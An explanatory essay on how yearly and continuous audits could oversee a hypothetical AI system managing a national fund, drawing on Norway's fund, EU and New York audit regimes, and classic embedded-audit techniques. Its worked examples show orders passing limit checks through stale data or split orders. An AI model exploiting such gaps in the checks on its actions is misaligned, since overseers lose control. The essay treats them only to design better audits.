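# Continuous Auditing and Annual Audits of Fast-Acting AI Managers

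## What is being audited, by whom and how often

An audit is an examination of an organisation's accounts or conduct by someone independent of the people who manage it. Governments and the funds they own usually have one every year, and the auditor's report comes out some months after the period it covers. Internal auditors, who work inside an organisation but outside its management, have developed a different method called continuous auditing. They build checks into the organisation's computer systems, and the checks run as transactions happen.

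The difference in speed would matter a good deal if a state handed a fund to an AI manager, an AI system that decides where the fund's capital goes without a person approving each decision. The system would work under a mandate, the written rules and limits within which a fund's manager may invest. No national fund is known to operate this way yet, so any claim about auditing one is an inference from accounting, economics, trading rules, the practice of public auditors and recent work on auditing AI. The nearest real case is in Norway, where people still make the investment decisions but use AI for much of the supporting work.

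### Who checks a public fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas revenues for future generations. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), worth $2.1 trillion in March 2026 according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*. The Ministry of Finance writes the fund's mandate, and Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through a separate arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM).

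Some of the mandate is numerical. *Strategy 28*, Norges Bank Investment Management's plan for the three years to 2028, states that the fund's benchmark is an index of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds, and that the fund may hold at most 7 percent of its value in unlisted real estate. The mandate also limits how far the fund's return can be expected to differ from the index's in normal markets to 1.25 percentage points. Norges Bank Investment Management put the actual figure at 0.37 at the end of 2025. A computer can check limits like these at any hour, but it cannot check in the same way whether the fund meets the mandate's requirement for the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk.

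Several auditors examine the fund. A *financial audit* is an independent check that accounts are fairly stated and, in the public sector, often that spending was lawful. The accounting firm EY does this for Norges Bank as its external auditor. The bank's Supervisory Council, whose 15 members are elected by parliament, appoints EY. According to the Council's *Report for 2025* (2026), EY goes through its results with the National Audit Office of Norway, which can use them in its own audit of the central government's accounts. The National Audit Office is Norway's *public audit office*, the independent state body that audits government and reports to parliament or the public.

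A *performance audit* is an independent review of whether public money was used economically, efficiently and effectively. Trading costs at Norway's Government Pension Fund Global show how it differs from a financial audit. Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that the fund had cut these costs by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025. Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, valued the saving at 4.8 billion kroner and called AI a significant part of the reason. In its own review of the same years, NBIM estimated the saving at 5.8 billion kroner and attributed some of it to better market conditions. A financial auditor would check that the fees the fund paid appear correctly in its accounts. A performance auditor would work out how much of the saving came from AI and how much would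 have come anyway, by comparing actual costs with what trading would otherwise have cost.

The Supervisory Council's own reviews come close to this kind of work. In one of them, the consultancy Advisense examined how the bank's Executive Board governs IT. It found the structure sound. But it thought NBIM's reports to the board contained too little information to show progress towards strategic goals, a weakness that checks on individual transactions would not have revealed.

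*Internal audit* is a function, separate from management, that gives an organisation's board an independent opinion on whether controls work. At Norges Bank, department managers and their everyday controls form what bankers call the first line, risk management and compliance staff form the second, and Internal Audit belongs to the third. It is independent of the first two and reports to the Executive Board, whose audit committee prepares Internal Audit's plans and reports for discussion.

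The Supervisory Council does not examine how the Executive Board uses its discretion. It can review the processes and documents behind a decision, but it does not replace the board's judgment with its own. Under an AI manager, the corresponding documents would presumably be records of what data the system had, which version was running and what it did. It is unclear whether those records would explain a decision as well as a committee paper does.

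The accounts and the council's statement to parliament are both yearly, and the council approved its statement for 2025 on 19 March 2026. The council met eight times in 2025 and dealt with 114 items, including regular reports on operational risk. The fund's overseers therefore already have contact with it outside the yearly audit, but only the audit ends in an independent opinion on the accounts.

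### Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring

*Continuous auditing* means automated audit checks whose results appear at the same time as the events checked, or shortly after. For example, an auditor might write a program that reads every new property purchase and recalculates what share of the fund is in unlisted real estate. If the share passes 7 percent, the program raises an *exception*, a transaction or pattern that an automated check flags for review, and the auditor looks into it. A program that runs every night on that day's purchases would also qualify, even though it doesn't run continuously.

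*Continuous monitoring* uses similar automated checks, but management runs them. The fund already does this. During 2023–2025 Norges Bank Investment Management modernised the risk system it uses to monitor compliance with its investment mandates. It also plans to monitor its data platform continuously, to catch failures before they disrupt operations. If the risk department ran the property check described above, that would also be monitoring, even if its code were identical to the auditor's.

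The distinction matters even when the code is the same, because whoever owns a test can change its threshold, sees its exceptions first and can decide that they do not matter. A risk manager may have good reason to loosen a test that raises too many false alarms, but a parliament that wants to know whether the fund kept to its mandate needs to hear from someone whose own work is not in question. Auditors can secure some of this independence by placing their own code inside the fund's systems, called an embedded audit module, or by reading a copy of the data from outside.

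Speed of detection is also different from speed of reporting. The *decision-to-report delay* is the time between a decision and the publication of the audit report that covers it. In a yearly audit, this delay lasts months. A continuous check may show an auditor an exception within seconds, but parliament and the public don't learn about it until the auditor has investigated it and published something.

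### Norway's fund and its use of AI

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has a small staff for the money it handles. At the end of 2025 it had 678 employees and a fund worth 21,268 billion kroner, or around $3 billion per employee. The fund earned 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, a return of 9.4 percent, according to NBIM's *Latest press releases* (2026).

Norges Bank Investment Management reports in *Strategy 28* that the fund makes about 49 million transactions a year, a figure often repeated in the press, and that 98 percent of them are automated. The total averages about 196,000 transactions a day over 250 trading days.

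The strategy does not define "transaction", but the word cannot mean a purchase or sale of a security, because Norges Bank Investment Management settled only 1,419,552 trades in 2023–2025, or roughly 470,000 a year and 1,900 per trading day. There are about a hundred transactions for every trade, and most of them are presumably the payments, confirmations and bookings that follow from trades and from holding securities. "Automated" describes how a transaction goes through the system and does not mean that a machine chose the investment.

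Even a fund that stays close to an index has to trade a good deal, as Tangen (2025) explained in an earlier appearance before parliament, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*. Companies keep entering and leaving the index, so the fund has to buy and sell them. It also had about 800 billion kroner of new cash to invest in 2024, from dividends, other income and oil and gas revenues. Its traders work around the clock from Singapore, Oslo, London and New York, according to Top1000funds' *How NBIM spots portfolio managers’ biases using AI*.

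Staff use AI to research companies, test the case for an investment, prepare for meetings with executives and collect news. AI models predict changes in the index, help reinvest dividends and generate signals for portfolio managers to consider. A tool called the Investment Simulator analyses managers' past trades and shows them their habits, such as holding losing shares for too long. The fund wants a later version to give advice in real time. Tangen told parliament that by May 2026 all 680 employees were using AI every day.

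None of this makes the fund an AI manager. At a seminar in March 2026, its officials said that AI systems would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still made errors. Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that in time some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) would make limited decisions on their own while "we just monitor what it does". Tangen said that, unlike some firms, the fund was not automating its investment decisions, except that AI helps to analyse when to trade and when to hold off.

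*Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, June 2026) describes an agentic system that screens some 7,000 companies in the fund's portfolio for problems such as supply-chain disruption or damage to reputation. The system flags possible risks, and human analysts investigate them. Nothing published since appears to show that the fund has let agents make investment decisions.

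NBIM manages and reports AI risks in the same way as other operational risks, and Norges Bank's Supervisory Council follows them through that regular reporting. This seems adequate for tools that inform human decisions, but less obviously so for a system that made the decisions itself.

### What an AI manager would change

A human investment committee works through meetings. Norges Bank's Executive Board met 16 times in 2025 and its Risk and Investment Committee met 12 times, according to the bank's *Annual Report of the Executive Board for 2025*. Each meeting has an agenda and papers that an auditor can read afterwards. Between meetings, portfolio managers make decisions every day, but each has a limited portfolio and limited authority, and they do not all think alike.

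An AI manager could make large and small decisions in one continuous process. This is an inference, and a cautious designer might well keep the two kinds of decision separate. If they were merged, there would be no natural time to discuss the fund's direction, and a change of course might consist of thousands of small trades, each unremarkable on its own.

The manager might also change between two audits. Suppliers release new versions of AI models, and customers switch. In a marketing case study, *NBIM accelerates sovereign wealth management with enterprise-wide AI transformation*, Anthropic says the fund tested several models on financial tasks and scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 highest. Anthropic sells that model, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the case study does illustrate that the fund chooses among particular versions, and a later version may replace any of them. Norges Bank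 Investment Management has also begun to upgrade its core systems more often. Funds replace human managers too, but a new portfolio manager takes over one portfolio on a known date. A new version of an AI manager could alter the behaviour of an entire fund overnight, and an auditor's findings about the old version might not hold for the new one.

The *example fund* is an invented fund that resembles Norway's in size and volume but is run by an AI manager. It has $2 trillion and makes about 200,000 transactions per trading day, or 50 million in a year of 250 trading days. Reviewing one day's transactions at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours, which is a full day's work for over 400 people. If the example fund had the same proportion of trades as Norway's, around 1,900 of the 200,000 transactions would be trades, and four people could review those in a day at the same pace. A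 reviewer could compare a trade with a limit in a minute, but would need far longer to judge whether the trade was a good idea.

If the example fund replaced its AI manager with a new version every three months, one year's audit would cover four versions, each responsible for about 12.5 million transactions. A fifth version would probably be in charge by the time the report appeared.

It is uncertain whether a report that arrives so late can change what the manager does. It is equally uncertain whether an audit fast enough to keep up with the manager can establish, as the late one does, that the accounts are fair and that the fund acted lawfully and used public money well.

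## The yearly audit cycle and the delay it creates

### How a financial audit runs

Norway's fund closes its books on 31 December, but the auditors of a large fund usually start work many months before year-end. They first plan the audit by learning how money and records move through the organisation and working out where a serious error could arise. In an investment fund, assets without a market price are an obvious place to look, because someone has to estimate their value.

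The team also sets *materiality*, the size above which an error could change the judgment of someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors of investment funds often start from about 1 percent of net assets, which would be $20 billion for the $2 trillion example fund. They list the errors they find but leave out trivial ones, commonly those below 5 percent of materiality, or $1 billion. An auditor could therefore find an honest error of $200 million and leave it off the list. Auditors treat fraud and questions of legality differently. For example, a public auditor may report quite a small payment if parliament never authorised it.

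Auditors then test controls, often in the autumn. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that no payment goes out until the broker's record of a trade matches the fund's own. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard ways to test one. Auditors inspect documents and system settings, watch staff carry out the procedure, question people who know it, ask outsiders to confirm facts, or repeat the procedure themselves.

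Nobody can do this by hand for every transaction, so auditors take samples. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases and an auditor examines *n* cases at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 cases and a failure rate of 5 percent, that chance is about 95 percent, so an auditor who finds no failures can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. In the example fund, though, a rate just below 5 percent could still mean nearly 2.5 million failures among the year's 50 million transactions.

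A sample of this size is less likely to catch a fault that lasts for only part of the year. Suppose the example fund uses four versions of its AI manager in a year, and one of them mishandles 1 percent of its transactions while the other three make no mistakes. A random sample of 60 from the whole year has a 14 percent chance of including a faulty transaction. If the auditor knows when the versions changed and takes 60 from each, the chance rises to 45 percent, but the auditor has to examine 240 transactions.

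Auditors may test an automated control once and then check that nobody has changed it, because a program that does a calculation correctly once should do it correctly every time. Solarova and colleagues point out that this reasoning suits ledgers and approval workflows, which stay the same unless someone deliberately alters them. It would presumably also suit a fixed check on an AI manager, such as one that blocks property purchases above a 7 percent ceiling. But the manager might judge two similar cases differently even if its version stayed the same, so testing its judgment once would not be enough.

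After year-end, the audit team checks the closing balances. It asks the custodian banks, which hold the fund's securities, to confirm what the fund owns. It compares prices with outside sources and checks that trades from the last days of December are recorded in the right year. Later events also provide evidence. If the fund sells a building in February for far less than its December valuation, the team has good reason to doubt that valuation.

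The auditor then issues an opinion. An *unqualified* opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects, and a *qualified* one means that they do so except for a particular matter. An *adverse* opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence issues a *disclaimer*, which gives no opinion. The organisation publishes the result with its accounts.

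### How a performance audit runs

A performance audit can follow its own timetable instead of the yearly cycle. The public audit office picks a subject and does a preliminary study to see whether an audit is feasible. It then sets the audit's questions and criteria, which define what would count as economical or effective in this case. During fieldwork, auditors collect data, read files, interview officials and often compare results with those of similar bodies. Before publishing the final report, they send a draft to the audited organisation, which can correct facts and dispute conclusions. They may return a year or more later to see what has changed.

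All this takes time, and EU financial rules give the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, a general limit of 13 months to draw up and adopt a special report, its usual form of performance audit. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local bodies, examined how New York City enforces its law on hiring algorithms. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The report came out in December 2025, when the oldest events it covered were 29 months old and the newest were about five months old.

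If the example fund replaced its AI manager every three months, it would replace four versions before a 13-month audit ended. The auditors could still usefully examine how the fund chooses, tests and supervises its versions, since those arrangements would probably change more slowly than the software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI companies, with periodic, deep assessments for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and quicker methods for the systems themselves.

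### Why the year became the unit

Parliaments vote money for a year at a time and want to know what happened to the last grant before they make the next. In Britain, the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act of 1866 required departments to draw up yearly accounts of the money parliament had voted. The Comptroller and Auditor General examined these accounts and reported to the House of Commons. Company law and taxation also follow a yearly cycle, so most organisations already keep their records by the year.

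The fixed closing date stops managers from choosing whichever moment makes their results look best. It also gives everyone the same portfolio to count, since two auditors who looked at a constantly trading fund an hour apart would see different holdings.

Waiting also improves the evidence. By March, late December trades have settled, missing documents have turned up and other parties have had time to dispute what the fund owes them. A same-day check can establish that a trade was within a limit, but none of this later evidence is available yet.

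The yearly audit also ends with a named auditor publicly signing one opinion on the accounts as a whole, and parliament can question the people responsible. An automated system could report exceptions all year, but someone would still have to weigh them together to reach such an opinion.

### How long a decision waits

Suppose a fund spreads its decisions evenly over the year and the audit report appears *L* months after year-end. A decision made *t* months into the year waits 12 − *t* months for the year to end, and then *L* months for the report:

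delay = 12 + *L* − *t*

A decision made on the last day of the year waits *L* months for the audit, and one made on the first day waits 12 + *L* months. The average decision comes six months into the year, so the average delay is 6 + *L* months. For an audit that covers *P* months instead of 12, the average delay is *P*/2 + *L* months.

Publishing faster can reduce the average delay only to six months, which is what would remain if the auditor reported on the day the books closed. Reducing it further would require each audit to cover a shorter period.

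Norway's fund reports fairly quickly. The Supervisory Council approved its 2025 statement on 19 March 2026, 78 days, or about 2.6 months, after year-end. If the statement was published immediately, the delay ranged from 2.6 to 14.6 months and averaged 8.6. When Tangen appeared before parliament in May 2026, the decisions of January 2025 were 16 months old. Norway's National Audit Office normally reports on the central government's accounts in the autumn, so *L* for its yearly report is closer to ten months.

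### What a fault could cost in the meantime

Suppose a fault costs the example fund 0.01 percent of its value, or $200 million, each trading day. If the report appears four months after year-end, the average delay is ten months, or about 210 trading days. Over that time, the fault would cost about $42 billion, compared with $200 million if someone caught it within a day. With Norway's average delay of 8.6 months, the loss would be about $36 billion.

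These figures assume that nobody notices the fault before the report appears, which is often unrealistic. Auditors tell management about serious problems when they find them, rather than waiting to publish. If the fault sent payments to the wrong account, the intended recipients would complain within days, and the fund's daily comparison of its own records with the bank's would probably reveal the error sooner. Losses from bad trades are harder to notice because an investment fund gains and loses money every day.

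The people who measure the fund's returns might still spot such losses by comparing the returns with the benchmark index. How soon they would spot them depends on how far returns normally stray from the index, which Norway's fund put at 0.37 percentage points a year. If this is a standard deviation and each day's deviation is independent of the last, the daily standard deviation is 0.37/√250, or about 0.023 points. A daily loss of 0.01 points is less than half of that, so it would not stand out on any single day.

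However, the loss adds up faster than the noise. After *n* days the accumulated loss is 0.01*n*, while the normal deviation is only about 0.023√*n*. The loss reaches twice the normal deviation after about 22 trading days. By then it would have cost the example fund $4.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the $42 billion.

The result depends on how much risk the fund takes. If the example fund strayed from its index by 1.25 percentage points a year, the limit in Norway's mandate, the fault would take 250 trading days to stand out, and the auditor's report might well come first. A fault one tenth as large, costing $20 million a day, would take almost nine years to stand out even at 0.37 points, and would cost $4.2 billion over a ten-month delay. Some breaches would never show up in returns, such as an AI manager buying shares that its mandate excluded, which might even make money for the fund.

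The yearly financial audit might also miss what everyone else had. If the fund lost $42 billion through bad trades and recorded the loss correctly, its accounts would be fair and the auditor would have no reason to qualify the opinion. The $42 billion is better read as the most that faster checking could save when auditors can detect a fault that nobody else sees.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

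The largest trial so far of yearly audits on fast-changing automated systems is in the European Union. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. It applies to those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The audits cover the algorithms that choose what each user sees, among other things.

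For each obligation the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and adds recommendations where something needs to improve. Companies have three months after the audit to publish the report, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The detailed audit rules, also on EUR-Lex, require each audited period to start immediately after the previous one, so that no time goes unexamined. The European Commission (2024) notes in the preamble to those rules that some cases may need more frequent audits.

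The delays are similar to those of financial audits. Google's second audit covered 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, and the reports in that round appeared around late November 2025. *L* was therefore about six months, and the average delay was about a year. The second audit of X, formerly Twitter, covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025). *L* was about five months, and the earliest events were 15 months old on publication.

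Nineteen services published audits in the first round, at the end of 2024 (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The second round covered 23. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 21 reports published by early December 2025, 19 of them with a negative overall opinion. One failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so these totals look worse than they are. KPMG (2026) found that 79 percent of conclusions on individual obligations were positive in the second round, up from 72 percent in the first, while the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent.

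This is only tentative evidence that yearly audits improve behaviour. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself. Its three categories add up to 100 percent in both years, so it has apparently left out obligations on which an auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor moved from a negative conclusion to none, the figures would look better even if the platform had changed nothing.

Something like this happened at X. In the first round its auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on how a platform assesses and reduces the risks it poses to society. X declined to follow the recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions where the Commission is already investigating, and BDO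 did so. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. But investigations can last for years, and in the meantime the yearly audits offer no conclusions on the matters that most need examining. A fund's auditor could likewise be tempted to withhold conclusions if a parliament opened an inquiry into the fund's AI manager.

Albert also found that when most first-round auditors examined risk management, they checked only that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and that its paperwork was in order. One rule they had to check is directly relevant to systems that change between audits, because it requires a platform to assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when this rule applies, but they did not say whether any particular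 launch should have triggered it. If a fund had to assess each important change to its AI manager in the same way, someone would have to define "important" in advance, or the fund would decide for itself which changes counted.

The audit methods may also be a poor fit for systems that change quickly. Solarova and colleagues compared first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three sets of rules about algorithms, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They describe the usual audit techniques as point-in-time checks for systems that stay fairly stable. They also cite research on TikTok's explanations of why users see particular videos. The app gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed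 these false ones. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied audit reports from all nineteen first-round services and also found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency data.

The third round was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, and the problem remained a year after the auditor had published its finding.

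The Commission imposes penalties under the Digital Services Act based on its own findings. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for transparency breaches it had been investigating since 2023. The yearly audits remain legally required while the Commission evaluates the whole Act. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites comments until 22 January 2027 and gives November 2027 as the target for finishing the evaluation.

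The regime now also covers a general-purpose AI service, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, a new service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, or around December 2026 for ChatGPT. Google's services were designated in April 2023, and their first audits were published about 19 months later. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around March 2028, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

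### Yearly bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use software to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported.

The central test is an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor makes the same comparison for race and ethnicity, usually from records of how the tool has treated past applicants. If the supplier updated the tool while those records were being collected, they may mix results from several versions, and a single ratio could hide a fault in the newest one. It is also unclear how much an update must change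 a tool before it needs a new audit.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law.

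Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports by early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began. They add that some of the auditors do not consider these audits a full evaluation of a hiring tool.

The State Comptroller then audited the city agency that enforces the law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt list other weaknesses, including inconsistent handling of complaints and little effort to find breaches that nobody had reported. The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in force in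 August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) advised employers on it.

Much of the trouble in New York therefore had a more basic cause than delay. Employers could decide that the law did not cover them, and the agency rarely contradicted them. A public fund would be easier to bring under audit because the state owns it. But some of the fund's systems could still escape audit if its managers were free to decide which ones counted as making investment decisions.

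### Illinois and the developers of AI models

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly outside audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

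The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty starts a year later, so nobody can yet say how well the audits work. They will apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's requirements for that framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this tests companies against their own standards. A fund that wrote the rules for its own AI manager could pass such an audit even if those rules were rather weak.

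Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the rules. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so *L* could be much longer than a month. The penalty for failing to have an audit, or for breaking the company's own framework, is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

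The legislature handled urgent matters through separate reports rather than the yearly audit. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. EU rules for algorithmic trading similarly combine a yearly review of the algorithms with controls that work during trading.

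The Act's future depends partly on the federal government. Three weeks before the signing, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that President Donald Trump had warned states against regulating AI. The Act lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict and also requires independent audits.

Some researchers think a year is too long for systems of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside evaluators to work continuously inside AI companies and publish detailed reports at least every three months. If each report took a month to prepare, the average delay would be two and a half months.

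Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. For a fund with an AI manager, the auditor's opinion on the system would then name the version examined and expire when the fund replaced that version. The opinion on the accounts could stand, because it covers a year that has already ended.

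## How audit checks are built into a running system

An auditor who wants to check a transaction while a computer processes it needs a way into the software. Accountants were asking for one by the 1970s, as companies replaced paper records with linked computer systems. *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977), by a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), recommended that designers put "audit hooks" into new systems, which were points where an auditor's own program could run during normal processing. It also warned that project teams tended to leave audit until a system was already working, when it cost more to add.

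Auditors have since developed several techniques, which find different faults. One purchase by the example fund can show how they differ.

Suppose the fund's mandate allows it to own at most 10 percent of any company. It holds 18.8 million of a company's 200 million shares, and the AI manager orders another 1.4 million. That would take the holding to 20.2 million shares, or 10.1 percent, which is over the limit. The order system, which passes the AI manager's orders to brokers, should block the purchase. But the company recently bought back and cancelled 10 million of its shares, and nobody has updated the fund's data. The system divides 20.2 million by the old total of 210 million, gets 9.6 percent and lets the order through.

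### Code inside the application

In 1989, Groomer and Murthy showed how to build embedded audit modules into programs that used Ingres, a commercial database. These modules are auditor's code placed inside an application. Groomer and Murthy also described an interface that let auditors read what the modules had captured. Their paper appears in the research collection *Continuous Auditing* (2018).

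In the example fund, a module would receive each order with the data the order system used, apply the auditor's rules, and copy any order that met one of them. A module that recalculated the fund's share of each company would detect if someone had switched off the 10 percent limit. However, it would probably miss this order, because it would use the same outdated share count and also get 9.6 percent.

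The copied transactions go into an *audit review file*, which auditors read later. The AICPA task force described an early version in which auditors could log every request of a certain kind, a fixed percentage of requests, or only those that met a condition. If the fund's auditors logged all orders above $50 million, they would find this one in the file the next morning. The entry would still show 9.6 percent, so they would discover the breach only if they looked up the company's share count themselves. A looser rule would log more orders than the auditors had time to read.

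A *snapshot* records a transaction's state at several points on its way through the system. For this order, the points might be the AI manager's instruction, the limit check, the message to the broker, the broker's confirmation, the entry in the accounts and the payment. The snapshot at the limit check would show that the system had used a figure of 210 million shares, but not that the figure was wrong. An auditor who had learned of the breach some other way could use the snapshot to find the cause in minutes.

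Snapshots take up a lot of storage, so auditors usually tag a selection of transactions and follow only those. Taking six snapshots of each of the fund's 50 million yearly transactions would produce 300 million records. Snapshots could presumably also capture the AI manager's data and version when it placed an order.

### Dummy transactions and parallel simulation

An *integrated test facility* lets auditors run invented transactions through the live system. They set up a dummy entity among the real records, work out how the system should treat the entity's transactions, and compare this with what the system actually does.

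The fund's auditors could test the limit by inventing a company with 200 million shares and entering an order that would take the fund's holding to 10.1 percent. The system would correctly reject it. This would show that the rule works, but it wouldn't reveal the fault in the real company's data, so the real order would still go through.

Dummy transactions are better at finding faults in the rules themselves. Suppose an update makes the order system compare each order with the morning's holding and ignore orders placed since. If the AI manager sent its purchase as 14 orders of 100,000 shares, each would appear to raise the holding to only 18.9 million, so all 14 would pass even with the correct share count. A dummy purchase split the same way would reveal the fault, while an embedded module that checked one order at a time would not.

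*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes a human version of this problem, in which a manager who may approve purchases of up to $1,000 repeatedly splits larger ones into parts. In trading, splitting an order is normal because a large order can move the price. A rule against splitting would therefore flag much of the fund's ordinary business, so an auditor would need a rule that adds up the parts.

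The auditors also have to remove dummy amounts from the accounts and make sure no dummy order reaches a broker. The test might work less well on the AI manager than on the order system, because an invented company would have no news coverage or price history, and the AI manager might treat it differently from a real one.

In *parallel simulation*, the auditor writes a separate program to do the same calculation as the system, runs real transactions through it and compares the results. The auditor's program would also get 9.6 percent if it took its share counts from the fund, but with counts from an outside supplier it would get 10.1 percent, and the auditor would find the breach.

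The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a second version of the calculation, and some differences will turn out to be mistakes in the auditor's program. This is manageable for a limit check, but the AI manager's investment choices are harder to check this way. Rerunning the same version of the AI manager on the same data would mostly show whether it gave the same answer twice. A model the auditor built independently might choose different investments without either model being wrong.

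### The AT&T system

The best-known early system for continuous auditing worked mainly from outside the application. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built it for AT&T's internal auditors. Work on the software began in 1987–88, after a survey of the internal audit organisation had identified large computer systems as potentially a very large risk to the company. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a conference paper, contrasted the method with more traditional audits. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper gave the best-known account of the system in 1991.

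AT&T's mainframes already produced routine reports for the people who ran its billing and other systems. The developers' only change to the application was an added instruction that sent an extra copy of each chosen report to an electronic mailbox. Another computer checked the mailbox about every ten minutes and forwarded new reports to the auditors' workstation. Programs there extracted the numbers the auditors wanted and stored them in a database. The auditors saw a flowchart of the billing system with current figures on it and could open any part for more detail.

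Vasarhelyi calls these figures *metrics*. For billing, they included the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total amount billed. The software raised an alarm when a metric exceeded its standard. It also checked relationships between metrics, which he calls *analytics*. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back.

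He extends the idea to a chain of steps, using an invented system that bills long-distance calls. Telephone companies send in tapes of call records, and on average 2.3 tapes make one dataset of 130,000 calls. A call costs 71 cents on average, and 47 percent of customers get a 25 percent discount. The expected billing per tape is therefore:

(130,000 ÷ 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.47 × 0.25) ≈ $35,400

If 100 tapes arrived and the system billed $3 million, the auditor would know that about $540,000 was missing without looking at a single call. The auditor could then compare the number of datasets, calls and accounts at each step to find where it went missing.

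A ratio works as an audit standard only if it is fairly stable. One that usually stays between 1.8 and 2.8 is a better standard than one that ranges from 1.6 to 3.0. An average can also hide differences between suppliers. In Vasarhelyi's example, the ratio is 0.7 for independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the Bell companies, so an auditor would do better with a separate standard for each group.

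An auditor of the example fund could use the same method. If the number of trades stayed the same but transactions fell from 200,000 to 150,000 a day, some payments or bookings might be missing. This check would not detect the order for 1.4 million shares, because one purchase hardly changes the day's totals.

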